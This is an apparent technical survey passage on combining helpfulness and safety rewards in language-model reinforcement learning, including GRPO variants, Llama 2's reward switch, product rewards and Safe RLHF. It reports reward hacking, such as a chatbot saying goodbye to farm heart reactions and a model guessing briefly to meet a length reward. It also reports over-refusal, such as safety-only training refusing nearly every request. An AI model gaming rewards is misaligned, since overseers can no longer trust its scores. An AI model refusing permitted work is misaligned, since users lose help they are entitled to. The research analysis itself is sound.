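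After its first training run, that model refused every harmless request in the evaluation. In the annotators' data, refusals appeared as good examples three times as often as bad ones, so the reward model gave a needless refusal almost the same score as a helpful answer. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data. To fix this, the researchers added poor refusals by hand and trained again. Rule-based rewards avoid this imbalance because the grader penalises a needless refusal as soon as the policy writes one.

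The added terms can also correct an overcautious reward model. When the researchers combined them with the reward model trained on human safety labels, over-refusal fell by 16 percentage points in medium-sized models. At that size, larger graders also reduced over-refusal, while safety stayed roughly constant. A higher share of prompts that call for refusal made the policy safer but more prone to over-refusal, so a developer can shift the balance by changing the mix of prompts, without changing any weight in the reward.

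### When one quality pays for another

In a linear sum, a high helpfulness score can offset a low safety score. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) shows how this happens with scores from Bradley–Terry reward models. The paper defines a response as good in some respect if people would prefer it to a reference response for the same prompt. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability of that is p = σ(r − r_ref), where r is the response's score and r_ref is the reference's. The difference r − r_ref is therefore the logit of p, log(p/(1 − p)).

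A response with a 0.9 probability of being helpful and a 0.9 probability of being harmless has odds of 9 to 1 on each, so its summed score is log 9 + log 9 = log 81. Another response has a 0.99 probability of being helpful but only a 0.45 probability of being harmless. Its odds are 99 to 1 and 9 to 11, so its summed score is log(99 × 9/11), which is also log 81. The two responses get the same score, although the second is more likely than not to be harmful.

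The proposed remedy is to pass each score through a log-sigmoid before adding:

u(x, y) = Σ log σ(rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ_ref(x))

Each term is now the logarithm of a probability, so the sum is the logarithm of the product of the probabilities. The first response gets log(0.9 × 0.9) = log 0.81 and the second gets log(0.99 × 0.45) = log 0.4455. With β = 1, the optimal policy raises the probability of the first relative to the second by a factor of 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8. Halving β to 0.5 squares this factor, to about 3.3.

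The product equals the probability that a response is good in every respect only if the judgements are independent. For a given prompt and response, knowing that someone found the response helpful must not change the chance that they find it harmless. This assumption could easily fail, for instance if a reader who misunderstands a response misjudges it on both counts. In the example, though, the first response ranks higher however dependent the judgements are, because its probability of being good on both counts is between 0.8 and 0.9, while the second's is between 0.44 and 0.45.

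The transformation also limits how much reward a response can gain by scoring very high on one measure. The slope of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), so an extra point of raw score adds about 0.95 per point when the response is three points below the reference, but only 0.05 when it is three points above. Suppose a response improves from a 99% to a 99.9% chance of beating the reference. With raw scores and β = 1, the optimal policy increases the better version's probability relative to the other by a factor of ten, even though the reward model probably can't detect such a small difference reliably. With the transformed score, the factor is 1.01.

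Someone still has to choose the references, and this choice sets the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, as weights would. If the reference for helpfulness is low, responses soon count as helpful enough, and training then concentrates on harmlessness. A reference also gives the score a meaningful zero, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry score lacks.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues trained separate helpfulness and harmlessness reward models on Anthropic's comparison data, then used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO. They compared the transformed sum with a weighted sum of raw scores, for which they tried nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best. A response counted as a win if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum won more often at every distance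 from the starting model. Close to the starting model, the policy has had little chance to exploit errors in the reward models, so the advantage there probably comes from the better way of combining scores. Further away, the raw sum's results got worse and the gap grew.

The comparison favours the transformation in one respect, because a win requires success on both qualities, which the transformed sum is designed to reward. The larger reward model was also trained on the same preference data as the two used in training, so it may share some of their errors. All the training prompts came from the helpfulness data, so the experiment provides less evidence about deliberately harmful requests.

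### What GRPO does to the sum

GRPO complicates this further because it rescales the total reward within each group of responses. Suppose a group has two responses, and each can earn one point for the task and one for safety. If their totals are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If their totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the second response is now better on both task and safety. (The figures in this part use the sample standard deviation, which divides by n − 1, while those in the wifi table divide by n.)

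Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA published in January, normalise each reward separately within the group and only then add the results:

advantage = w₁A₁ + … + w_nA_n, where Aₖ = (reward k − its group mean) / its group standard deviation

A final step normalises these sums across the whole batch, so that adding more rewards does not make the updates larger. Before that step, the pair with totals 0 and 1 has advantages of ±0.71, and the pair with totals 0 and 2 has advantages of ±1.41.

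*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes two problems of scale that separate normalisation addresses. First, the reward with the largest numbers can dominate the total. The second problem arises when rewards pull in opposite directions, as helpfulness and safety often do on harmful requests. Suppose four responses have task scores of 8, 6, 4 and 2 and harm scores of 8, 6, 4 and 1.9. Their totals, task minus harm, are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, so GRPO gives the last response an advantage of 1.5 because of a difference that may be noise. GDPO's advantages are all smaller than 0.02 in magnitude before the batch step.

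The NVIDIA experiments cover tool use, mathematics and code. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to call software tools with an average accuracy of 32.8% under GDPO and 30.2% under GRPO, and it used the correct format 80.7% of the time under GDPO and 76.3% under GRPO. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation gave an accuracy of 29.3%, and the model never learned the format. In mathematics, one reward was for correct answers and the other for staying under 4,000 tokens. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 53.1% on AIME competition problems with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO, and it broke the length limit less often with GDPO (0.2% against 2.1%). It had scored 55.4% before training, so the length reward lowered accuracy under both methods.

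The same experiments showed that reducing a reward's weight can have little effect when that reward is much easier to earn than the others. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly changed that share. A harm term may behave similarly, because a policy can satisfy it by refusing, which is far easier than learning to give a useful and safe answer.

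None of these experiments included a safety reward. GDPO rescales the harm score separately within each group, so small differences in harm count as much as large ones, just as small differences in total reward do in GRPO. On harmless prompts, noise in the harm scorer therefore keeps its full influence even when the task scores differ widely. The weight on the harm score also sets the penalty per standard deviation of harm within the group instead of per point.

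*Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains agents for caregiving, objects that GDPO can give a positive total advantage to a response that breaks a safety rule. Safety is one of five normalised rewards in the paper's setting, so high enough scores on the other four can outweigh the violation.

GDPO also leaves one important kind of tie in place. In *BalCapRLa*, a paper on image captions, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove that separate rewards affect a response's advantage under GRPO only through their sum, so different combinations with the same sum are indistinguishable. Liu, Dong and colleagues illustrate the problem with three responses whose first rewards are 1, 1 and 0 and whose second rewards are 0, 0 and 1. They state that GDPO gives these responses non-zero advantages, which is true for each reward separately, but with equal weights the two advantages cancel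 exactly. The same cancellation can be expected on a harmful request if every response either complies (1 for the task, 0 for safety) or refuses (0 for the task, 1 for safety). The model then learns nothing from the reward under either method unless the developer weights safety differently from the task.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, tested GDPO on helpfulness and harmlessness, using two models and general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average score over both qualities and three test sets was 5.43 with GRPO and 5.60 with GDPO. For Llama3.2-3B, it was 5.76 with either method, but harmlessness was slightly lower with GDPO on all three test sets. The scores came from the same reward models that supplied the training reward, so they can't show whether the policy learned to exploit those models' errors.

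Their own method discards responses whose two advantages have opposite signs, so that the advantages don't cancel. The stricter version raised the averages to 5.70 for Qwen and 5.81 for Llama. On harmful requests, however, the discarded responses would include many of the important ones. In the wifi example, the break-in guide is above average for the task and below average for safety, so the update would no longer directly lower its probability. The tools-only answer and the bare refusal would also be discarded. Only the safe alternative would remain, and because the method scales the update by the share of responses it keeps, this prompt would have a quarter of its normal weight.

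### Weights in a live product

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Meta used fixed weights on its Meta AI chatbot. Users can mark a message with a heart, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The researchers trained a model to predict these "love" reactions and used its prediction as a third objective alongside helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 throughout, while love had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

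Each of the three objectives had its own prompts and reward model, and these weights set how much each objective counted in training rather than combining three scores for the same response. The policy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, wrote four responses to each prompt, and training reinforced the selected one, with a KL penalty. Keeping the objectives separate avoids the problem of comparing scales within one response, but it also means that the safety model never scores responses to the love prompts. The love model tended to penalise justified refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped, so the researchers relied on the safety objective to offset this.

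Each version of the chatbot then answered at least a million prompts from real users. Love reactions rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the higher one, while helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts for the two versions. The weight on safety had stayed at 0.3, but its share of the total weight had dropped from 30% to 27% in the moderate version and 23% in the higher one. Keeping the safety weight constant therefore does not guarantee a constant level of safety, which also depends on the other terms in the reward.

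The policy also learned to raise its love score by saying goodbye. People often leave a heart when a conversation ends, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The share of responses with the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and 2.8%, and the most heavily trained version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who were still typing. Han, Chen and colleagues limited the problem by trying several weights, and suggest that rewarding love only when the helpfulness score is high would work better.

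## Letting the safety score override the task reward

The Meta researchers suggested rewarding love only when helpfulness is high, which makes one score depend on another. Developers can likewise make the task reward depend on safety, so that an unsafe response earns little or nothing even if it does the task perfectly. A weighted sum doesn't ensure this unless the safety weight is very large. Alternatives include switching between the two scores, multiplying them, capping the reward for unsafe text, and replacing that reward with a fixed penalty.

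### Llama 2's switch

Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes an early version. The developers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, each with scores between 0 and 1. They also tagged the prompts that might draw an unsafe response. During PPO training, the reward was:

reward = safety score, if the prompt is tagged or the safety score is below 0.15

reward = helpfulness score, otherwise

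The rule never adds the two scores, so one cannot offset the other. We can apply it to the wifi example from the first section by dividing the scores by 10 and defining safety as 1 minus harm.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward, tagged prompt | Reward, untagged prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: complete guide | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| B: tools only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C: safe alternative | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
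| D: bare refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

If the prompt is tagged, the guide gets the lowest reward, but the safe alternative and the bare refusal tie because helpfulness no longer counts. If the prompt is untagged, the guide's safety score of 0.2 is above the threshold, so the guide gets the highest reward of the four. Such misses were probably common, since only 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's safety test set fell below the threshold. Of all the responses that fell below it, 89% were unsafe.

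The switch can also rank a less safe response above a safer one near the threshold. A response with a safety score of 0.14 receives a reward of 0.14, while one that scores 0.16 for safety and 0.05 for helpfulness receives only 0.05. Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* criticises how the scheme handles cases in which the two reward models disagree strongly.

Before each update, the developers converted the reward to a logit, log(R/(1 − R)), and standardised the results. The logit spreads out rewards near 0 and 1. A fall in R from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers the logit by 2.3, about as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.09, so making a very unsafe response slightly less unsafe can still increase its reward.

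In a separate experiment, the developers held the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples and raised the number of safety examples in steps from zero to about 100,000. Safety scores improved and average helpfulness scores stayed the same. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary prompts. It refused a far larger share of 210 harmless prompts chosen to look dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. The experiment varied the data and not the reward rule, so it doesn't show whether switching the reward to the safety score causes over-refusal.

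### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies two scores. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) explain that earlier models such as o3 had learned to either answer or refuse each request, so their safety depended on how the user phrased it. For example, o3 fully answered a request for the electrical specifications to ignite a pyrogen, a material used in fireworks, when it was worded like an engineering exercise. It refused a blunter request for the same information.

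The new reward depends on what the response contains:

reward = h × s

The safety score s is 1 if the response complies fully with OpenAI's content policy and 0 if it is a severe or definite violation, with values in between for minor or borderline violations. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A response can earn it by doing what the user asked (direct helpfulness) or by serving the user's wider interests (indirect helpfulness), for example by explaining a refusal and offering a safe alternative.

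Suppose a developer adds the two scores and counts helpfulness double. A fully helpful but unsafe response (h = 1, s = 0) gets 2 points and a less helpful but safe one (h = 0.4, s = 1) gets 1.8, so the unsafe response ranks higher. Multiplying the scores gives them 0 and 0.4, which reverses the ranking. Counting helpfulness double in the product would double every reward and leave the ranking unchanged. A developer who wants more caution could instead square the safety score (h × s²), which lowers a borderline score of 0.5 to 0.25 and leaves scores of 0 and 1 unchanged.

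Multiplying the task and safety scores works only if neither can be negative. A Bradley–Terry helpfulness score can be negative, and if it is −2, a safe response (s = 1) gets a reward of −2 while an equally unhelpful unsafe one (s = 0) gets 0.

A useless but safe reply also earns zero, since h is 0. In the wifi example, the products are 0.18 for the break-in guide, 0.36 for the tools-only answer, 0.50 for the safe alternative and 0 for the bare refusal. Under GRPO, the advantages are −0.43, +0.53, +1.28 and −1.38 in the same order, so the bare refusal loses even more probability than the break-in guide. When the sum counted harm twice, the refusal gained probability. The scheme therefore depends on indirect helpfulness, because without it every refusal would earn nothing and a policy could gain reward only by complying to some extent.

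**How OpenAI trained the models.** OpenAI used the product in the second of two training stages. In the first, a reasoning model answered safety-related prompts using the relevant policy, and the new model learned to imitate the answers without seeing the policy. The answers were of three kinds: a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour. The old policy required the model to refuse prompts that sought advice for wrongdoing. The new one is based on whether the response would make harm materially easier, so the model may outline the common methods of car thieves but may not give working instructions. If the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

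Yuan and colleagues trained two models with a set-up similar to that of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The models differed only in their safety training, which taught one to refuse and the other to use safe-completion. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many ways besides safety training. All four models answered each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users four times. A reasoning model graded each response as safe or unsafe and rated the helpfulness of the safe ones from 1 to 4. It also classified each prompt as benign, malicious or dual-use (unclear intent).

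In the controlled pair, safe-completion training made responses to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. Safety fell slightly on the malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Helpfulness rose slightly on benign and dual-use prompts and by more than a point on malicious ones. Part of the gain on malicious prompts comes from the rating scale, which gives 1 to a flat refusal, 2 to general safety advice and 3 to a concrete alternative. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

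The remaining unsafe responses were also less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, some of them harmless, the two controlled models were equally safe, and the safe-completion model was about half a point more helpful. Of o3's unsafe responses to these prompts, 42.7% carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

Three to five outside reviewers compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They didn't know which model wrote which response, and they used their own judgement of safety instead of OpenAI's policy.

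| Measure | Controlled pair: refusal training | Controlled pair: safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of responses rated safe | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Share of comparisons won on helpfulness | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.56 |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Reviewers also preferred the safe-completion models when asked to weigh helpfulness and safety together. The share of responses with the lowest safety rating fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking.

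This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the multiplication contributed, because the safe-completion model also learned from different examples in the first stage. A third model trained on the sum of the same two scores would have helped separate the effects, but Yuan and colleagues report no such comparison.

A product can also favour risky answers. Suppose a full answer to a dual-use question has a helpfulness of h = 1 and an even chance of being rated perfectly safe or completely unsafe. It earns 0.5 on average, whereas a general overview that is always rated perfectly safe but has a helpfulness of 0.4 earns 0.4, so training favours the full answer. The product gives an unsafe response the same zero reward as a useless one. The log-sigmoid sum of Wang and colleagues penalises such risks much more heavily, because it adds the logarithms of two probabilities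 and so falls without limit as either one approaches zero.

### What happens when only safety counts

Safety-only rewards tend to produce over-refusal. A refusal is a safe response to almost any request, so it gets the maximum score, and a careful, useful answer can't score higher. The useful answer may even score lower, because the scorer will sometimes flag it by mistake, as with the question about killing a Python process.

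The Qwen Team tested this on Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer directly or reason first. Its safety-only reward was 1 if Qwen3Guard labelled both the reasoning and the answer "safe", and 0 otherwise. A "controversial" label therefore counted as unsafe. The second reward, called hybrid, also used a helpfulness score W from a separate reward model:

reward = min(−10, W), if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe

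reward = min(−5, W), if the answer is a refusal

reward = W, otherwise

Because min takes the smaller number, an unsafe response can't earn more than −10, however helpful it is, and a refusal can't earn more than −5. The same cap applies to justified and needless refusals, so refusing to explain how to make a bomb can't earn more than −5 either. The intended order (a useful safe answer first, then a refusal, then an unsafe answer) holds only while W stays in its usual range. A safe answer with a W of −7 would rank below a refusal that earns −5.

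Under GRPO's group normalisation, a refusal gains probability when its reward is above the group's mean. Suppose a refusal receives −5. If the other three responses in its group receive −10, 1 and 2, the refusal's advantage is −0.41 and it loses probability. If the other three all receive −10, its advantage is +1.73. The hybrid reward therefore reinforces refusing when the policy's other attempts are all unsafe, and discourages it once the policy can write responses that score higher.

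The training prompts were all harmful requests from WildJailbreak. For each one, the researchers sampled eight responses and dropped the prompt if all eight were safe or all eight were unsafe. They trained with Group Sequence Policy Optimization, an algorithm similar to GRPO, and tested on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless prompts. Two models other than Qwen3Guard judged safety, so that a policy that had only learned to exploit Qwen3Guard's errors would not score well.

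| Measure (%) | Direct: before | Direct: safety-only | Direct: hybrid | Reasoning: before | Reasoning: safety-only | Reasoning: hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | 47.5 | 99.7 | 86.5 | 43.8 | 99.7 | 83.4 |
| Safe, according to WildGuard | 64.7 | 100.0 | 98.1 | 59.0 | 100.0 | 97.4 |
| Refusals | 12.9 | 96.6 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 95.2 | 6.2 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests, win rate) | 9.5 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 13.7 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
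| GPQA | 41.7 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 55.9 | 53.1 | 51.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 19.1 | 19.5 | 18.2 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 63.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 26.4 | 25.8 | 27.7 | 48.4 | 46.7 | 47.5 |

With the safety-only reward, the model became almost perfectly safe by refusing almost everything. With the hybrid reward, it was much safer than before training and also refused less often, at a rate of 5.3%. The Qwen Team reports only one refusal rate per model, so this figure doesn't show how many harmless requests the model still refused.

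The two judges disagree about how safe the hybrid model is. In direct mode, WildGuard rated 1.9% of its responses unsafe, while Qwen3-235B rated 13.5% unsafe. Qwen3-235B was also stricter before training, but the gap almost disappears for the safety-only model because both judges rate refusals as safe. The judges probably disagree about the hybrid model because it often gives partial answers to harmful requests, which are the hardest responses to classify. The hybrid reward appears to sacrifice almost no safety only when WildGuard is the judge.

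Results on the general benchmarks were mixed. The hybrid model did better than the original on Arena-Hard, where its helpfulness reward probably helped. But in reasoning mode it lost 4.7 points on GPQA and 2.1 on AIME, more than the safety-only model lost on each. The Qwen Team concludes that the hybrid model keeps high general ability, a conclusion that understates the drop on GPQA.

Other researchers have also found that safety-only training makes models less helpful. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, every checkpoint of a Llama model trained this way lost to the starting model on AlpacaEval. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) finds that teaching a model to reason about the user's intent before it answers only partly reduces over-refusal. The paper proposes separate rewards for considering risky readings of a request and for still ending with a safe answer.

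### Borderline requests and rewards near zero

The reward formulas differ most on borderline requests. Suppose a chemistry question has both legitimate and harmful uses, and the policy writes three responses. A detailed answer scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, a general overview scores 0.6 and 0.9, and a refusal with alternatives scores 0.3 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.40, 0.54 and 0.30, which favours the overview. Llama 2's switch would favour the detailed answer if the prompt were untagged, because 0.4 is above the threshold of 0.15. A graded safety-only reward would favour the refusal. Under the hybrid reward, the detailed answer gets at most −10 if the guard model labels it unsafe. Otherwise, it keeps its full helpfulness score and probably wins.

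Multiplying helpfulness by safety can also fail to discourage harm when every response in a group is unsafe. If all the safety scores are exactly zero, the rewards are equal and GRPO gives every response an advantage of zero. Scores just above zero are worse, because GRPO then reinforces the most helpful unsafe responses. Suppose four break-in guides have helpfulness scores of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, and each has a safety score of 0.02. Their rewards lie between 0.006 and 0.018, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the common factor of 0.02. The most helpful guide gets an advantage of +1.50, exactly as it would with no safety score. Developers who use this product with GRPO should therefore set very low safety scores to zero, or handle unsafe responses outside the group comparison.

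Without that division, small improvements can add very little when the reward is near zero. The gain from a small improvement in safety is proportional to helpfulness, and vice versa. Raising safety by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward of a perfectly helpful response but only 0.01 if its helpfulness is 0.1. A policy that mostly writes curt refusals therefore gains little from small changes unless they make its refusals more useful.

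### Minimums, gates and vetoes

Another way to require both qualities is to use the lower of the two scores as the reward. The minimum favors responses that are mediocre in both respects more than a product does. For example, scores of 0.5 and 0.6 beat scores of 0.4 and 1 under the minimum, but lose under the product (0.30 against 0.40). *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a minimum only on harmless prompts, so that a needless refusal can't earn a high reward from its safety score. On harmful prompts, its reward prioritizes safety. Like Llama 2's switch, this requires sorting the prompts beforehand.

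*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes several rewards of this kind in an open-weight model. When the model began to ask unnecessary follow-up questions, its developers added two graders, one for padding and one for withheld content, which includes unwarranted refusals. They multiplied the helpfulness reward by a factor from each grader, and weighted each type of flag according to how often human labels confirmed it. For instructions with many requirements, the reward was 1 if the response met all of them and 0 otherwise. This produced a larger number of fully correct responses than averaging the requirements did, but it can make rewards rare. The prompts had about 22 requirements each, so a policy that met each one 90% of the time, independently, would earn the reward on only a tenth of its attempts. All the attempts in a group of eight would fail 43% of the time.

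Rewarding a policy only when it shows both qualities doesn't always prevent it from learning only the easier one. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. Qwen3-4B solved 63% of problems within four attempts when trained on correctness alone, but only 22% when trained on the sum of the two rewards, because it learned to guess in about nine tokens. Training on the minimum of the two rewards also gave 22%. Under the minimum, a short guess earns the full reward whenever it happens to be correct, while a correct but long solution earns nothing.

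Something similar could happen with safety if a stock reply is always safe and occasionally helpful. Wang and colleagues saw policies trained on a raw harmlessness score drift towards advising users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional. If such advice also scores as indirectly helpful, training on the product of the safety and task scores would reinforce it too.

Lowering the weight on the easier reward does not reliably work under GRPO. If no response in a group solves the problem, only the easier reward differs between responses, and normalisation cancels its weight. When Li and colleagues used a smaller model and rewarded negative answers instead of short ones, the model eventually gave almost only negative answers at every weight they tried, from 0.1 to 0.5.

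Their solution is to choose one reward as an anchor, a, and count the other, b, only when the anchor is satisfied:

reward = a(1 + λb) / (1 + λ)

With correctness as the anchor and λ = 1, Qwen3-4B solved 58% of problems, and its responses were 44% shorter than with correctness alone. The experiments didn't include safety, but under the same formula and λ, with safety as the anchor, an unsafe response would earn 0, a safe but useless one 0.5, and a safe and useful one 1. This ranks bare refusals above harmful answers, whereas multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores rewards both equally. With helpfulness as the anchor, a harmful but helpful answer would earn 0.5 and a bare refusal 0, which is the wrong order for a harmful request.

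Li and colleagues choose the anchor by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes the policy least. For safety, this test could give the wrong anchor. Training on the safety reward alone raised Qwen3-4B's refusal rate from 13% to 97%, a change large enough that helpfulness might well be chosen instead.

*AUDITPLAN* (2026) uses a different kind of gate. The model writes a plan before it answers, and a safe answer earns full credit only if the plan correctly identifies the threat. A correct plan earns 2 points with a safe answer and loses 2 with an unsafe one. A wrong plan with a safe answer loses half a point, which penalizes blanket refusals when the model has misjudged the request. But a wrong plan with an unsafe answer earns 0, half a point more than with a safe answer. The full reward includes a separate safety term, whose weight must be large enough to reverse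 that order.

A veto changes the advantage instead of the reward. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?*, the caregiving study from the previous section, a judge checks each conversation for serious safety violations. Conversations with a violation get a fixed advantage of −λ, and the rest keep their normal advantage. The penalty doesn't depend on the other responses in the group, so it still works when every response is harmful. For example, if all four responses in a group were break-in guides, all four would lose probability.

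The study tested the veto on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model that talks to simulated dementia patients. Adding only the veto to GDPO cut the share of conversations with a violation from 7.6% to 2.8%, while the quality-of-care score fell from 0.74 to 0.72. Two other changes, rank-based scores and rewards for each turn of the conversation, raised the quality score to 0.82 but left violations at 6.8%. Combining the veto with these two changes reduced violations to 2.1% and kept the quality score at 0.82.

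The paper states that a violating conversation always gets a lower advantage than a safe one in the same group, but this is guaranteed only if λ is above 5. The normal advantage is the sum of five scores between −1 and 1, so a poor but safe conversation could get as little as −5. The veto also depends on the judge's accuracy, because a conversation flagged by mistake loses all credit for good care.

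A weighted sum can have the same effect as a veto if the safety weight is large enough. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) trains vision-language models to ask for clarification when a request may be risky. Its reward adds points for safety, helpfulness and brevity, and subtracts them for refusing harmless requests. Each score lies between 0 and 1, so if the safety weight exceeds the other three weights combined, every safe response outranks every unsafe one. In early runs, the weights on safety and over-refusal were nearly equal, and the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests.

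## Setting a limit on harm and letting the penalty weight adjust

Every reward described so far contains a number that somebody has to choose by trial, such as a weight, a threshold or a cap. The developer trains a model, measures how harmful it is and tries again. In constrained training, the developer instead states how much harm is acceptable, and the training software adjusts the penalty weight until the policy meets that limit. The problem becomes:

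maximise the average of r(x, y) minus the KL penalty, subject to: average of c(x, y) ≤ d

Here r is the task reward, c is the cost (a harm score) and d is the limit.

### From a limit to a penalty

The standard method turns the limit into a penalty with a variable weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, which can't be negative:

L(π, λ) = average r − KL penalty − λ(average c − d)

Suppose an opponent picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the average cost is above d, the opponent can lower L without bound by raising λ. If the average cost is below d, a positive λ would increase L, so the opponent picks zero and L equals the original objective. The policy with the highest worst-case L is therefore the best policy that meets the limit.

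For a fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the best policy, π_λ, is the one that the KL formula from the first section gives for the fixed-weight reward r − λc. That leaves the choice of λ. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the right λ minimises g(λ), the value of L at π_λ, and that the slope of g is d minus the average cost under π_λ. When the cost is above the limit, the slope is negative, so moving downhill means raising λ. (The argument needs at least one policy that stays below the limit with room to spare.) Training alternates between two steps:

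1. Sample responses and update the policy with the reward r − λc.
2. Change λ to max(0, λ + α(average cost − d)), where α is a step size.

Take the wifi example again, with β = 4, a starting model that writes the four responses equally often, and a limit of 2 on average harm. Suppose α is 0.4 and the policy reaches its optimum before each change of λ.

| λ | Probability of the break-in guide | Probability of the safe alternative | Average harm | Average task score | Change in λ |
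|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51% | 19% | 5.08 | 7.03 | +1.23 |
| 1.23 | 12% | 53% | 1.77 | 4.93 | −0.09 |
| 1.14 | 14% | 51% | 1.96 | 5.05 | −0.02 |
| 1.12 | 14% | 50% | 1.99 | 5.07 | 0.00 |

The first change is (5.08 − 2) × 0.4 = 1.23. This is slightly too much, so λ comes back down and settles at about 1.12. A fixed weight of 1.12 would have led to the same policy, so the limit doesn't make a better trade-off possible, but it saves the developer from searching for the weight. The policy still writes the complete guide 14% of the time because the limit applies only to average harm.

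In practice, the policy takes only a small step between updates to the multiplier λ. λ can therefore keep rising while the policy is still adjusting, which leaves the penalty too strong afterward. Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, notes that such methods often oscillate or fail to stay within the limit. When there are several limits, each has its own multiplier, as in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026).

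### Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues brought this method to language models in 2023. They started from Alpaca-7B, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B tuned on 52,000 instruction-following examples. Alpaca-7B suited the experiment because it gave both harmful and harmless answers, sometimes to the same prompt.

The Safe RLHF annotators judged helpfulness and harm separately. To test whether this mattered, the researchers had the first round's responses relabelled with a single overall preference and trained a model on those labels with ordinary PPO. The model became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. In spot checks, the researchers approved at least 90% of the separate labels but less than 80% of the overall preference labels.

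Ideally, every response would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that for every possible response, so Dai and colleagues limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two, which left a margin below the boundary between safe and unsafe. They estimated the average cost with a moving average and updated the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive. The policy update used the combined advantage

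(A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ)

where A_r comes from the reward model and A_c from the cost model. When λ is 1, the two count equally. When λ is 3, the task counts for a quarter and safety for three quarters. Dividing by 1 + λ lets the multiplier shift the balance without making the updates larger.

In each round, the current model wrote three to six responses per prompt, annotators labelled them, and the researchers trained new reward and cost models before updating the policy. From the second round on, they also attacked the latest model and added prompts that had exposed weaknesses. By the third round, the model was safe enough that training mostly improved helpfulness.

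Annotators labeled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the model's responses after the third round. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The new prompts, labels and scorers in each round contributed to these gains, so the multiplier doesn't explain all of the improvement. Many of the evaluation prompts came from harm categories and attacks, so the results provide little evidence about over-refusal.

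The comparison with fixed weights isolates the multiplier's effect better. Dai and colleagues trained models with weights of 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 on the cost, and GPT-4 compared each one with Alpaca-7B. Weights of 5 or more improved harmlessness but reduced helpfulness, and weights of 0.5 or less did the opposite. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both, but less than Safe RLHF did. In theory, some fixed weight should do as well as the adjustable one, but only once the policy is fully trained. Safe RLHF's advantage may come from changing the weight during training, or the best fixed weight may lie between the ones they tried.

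### When very safe answers offset unsafe ones

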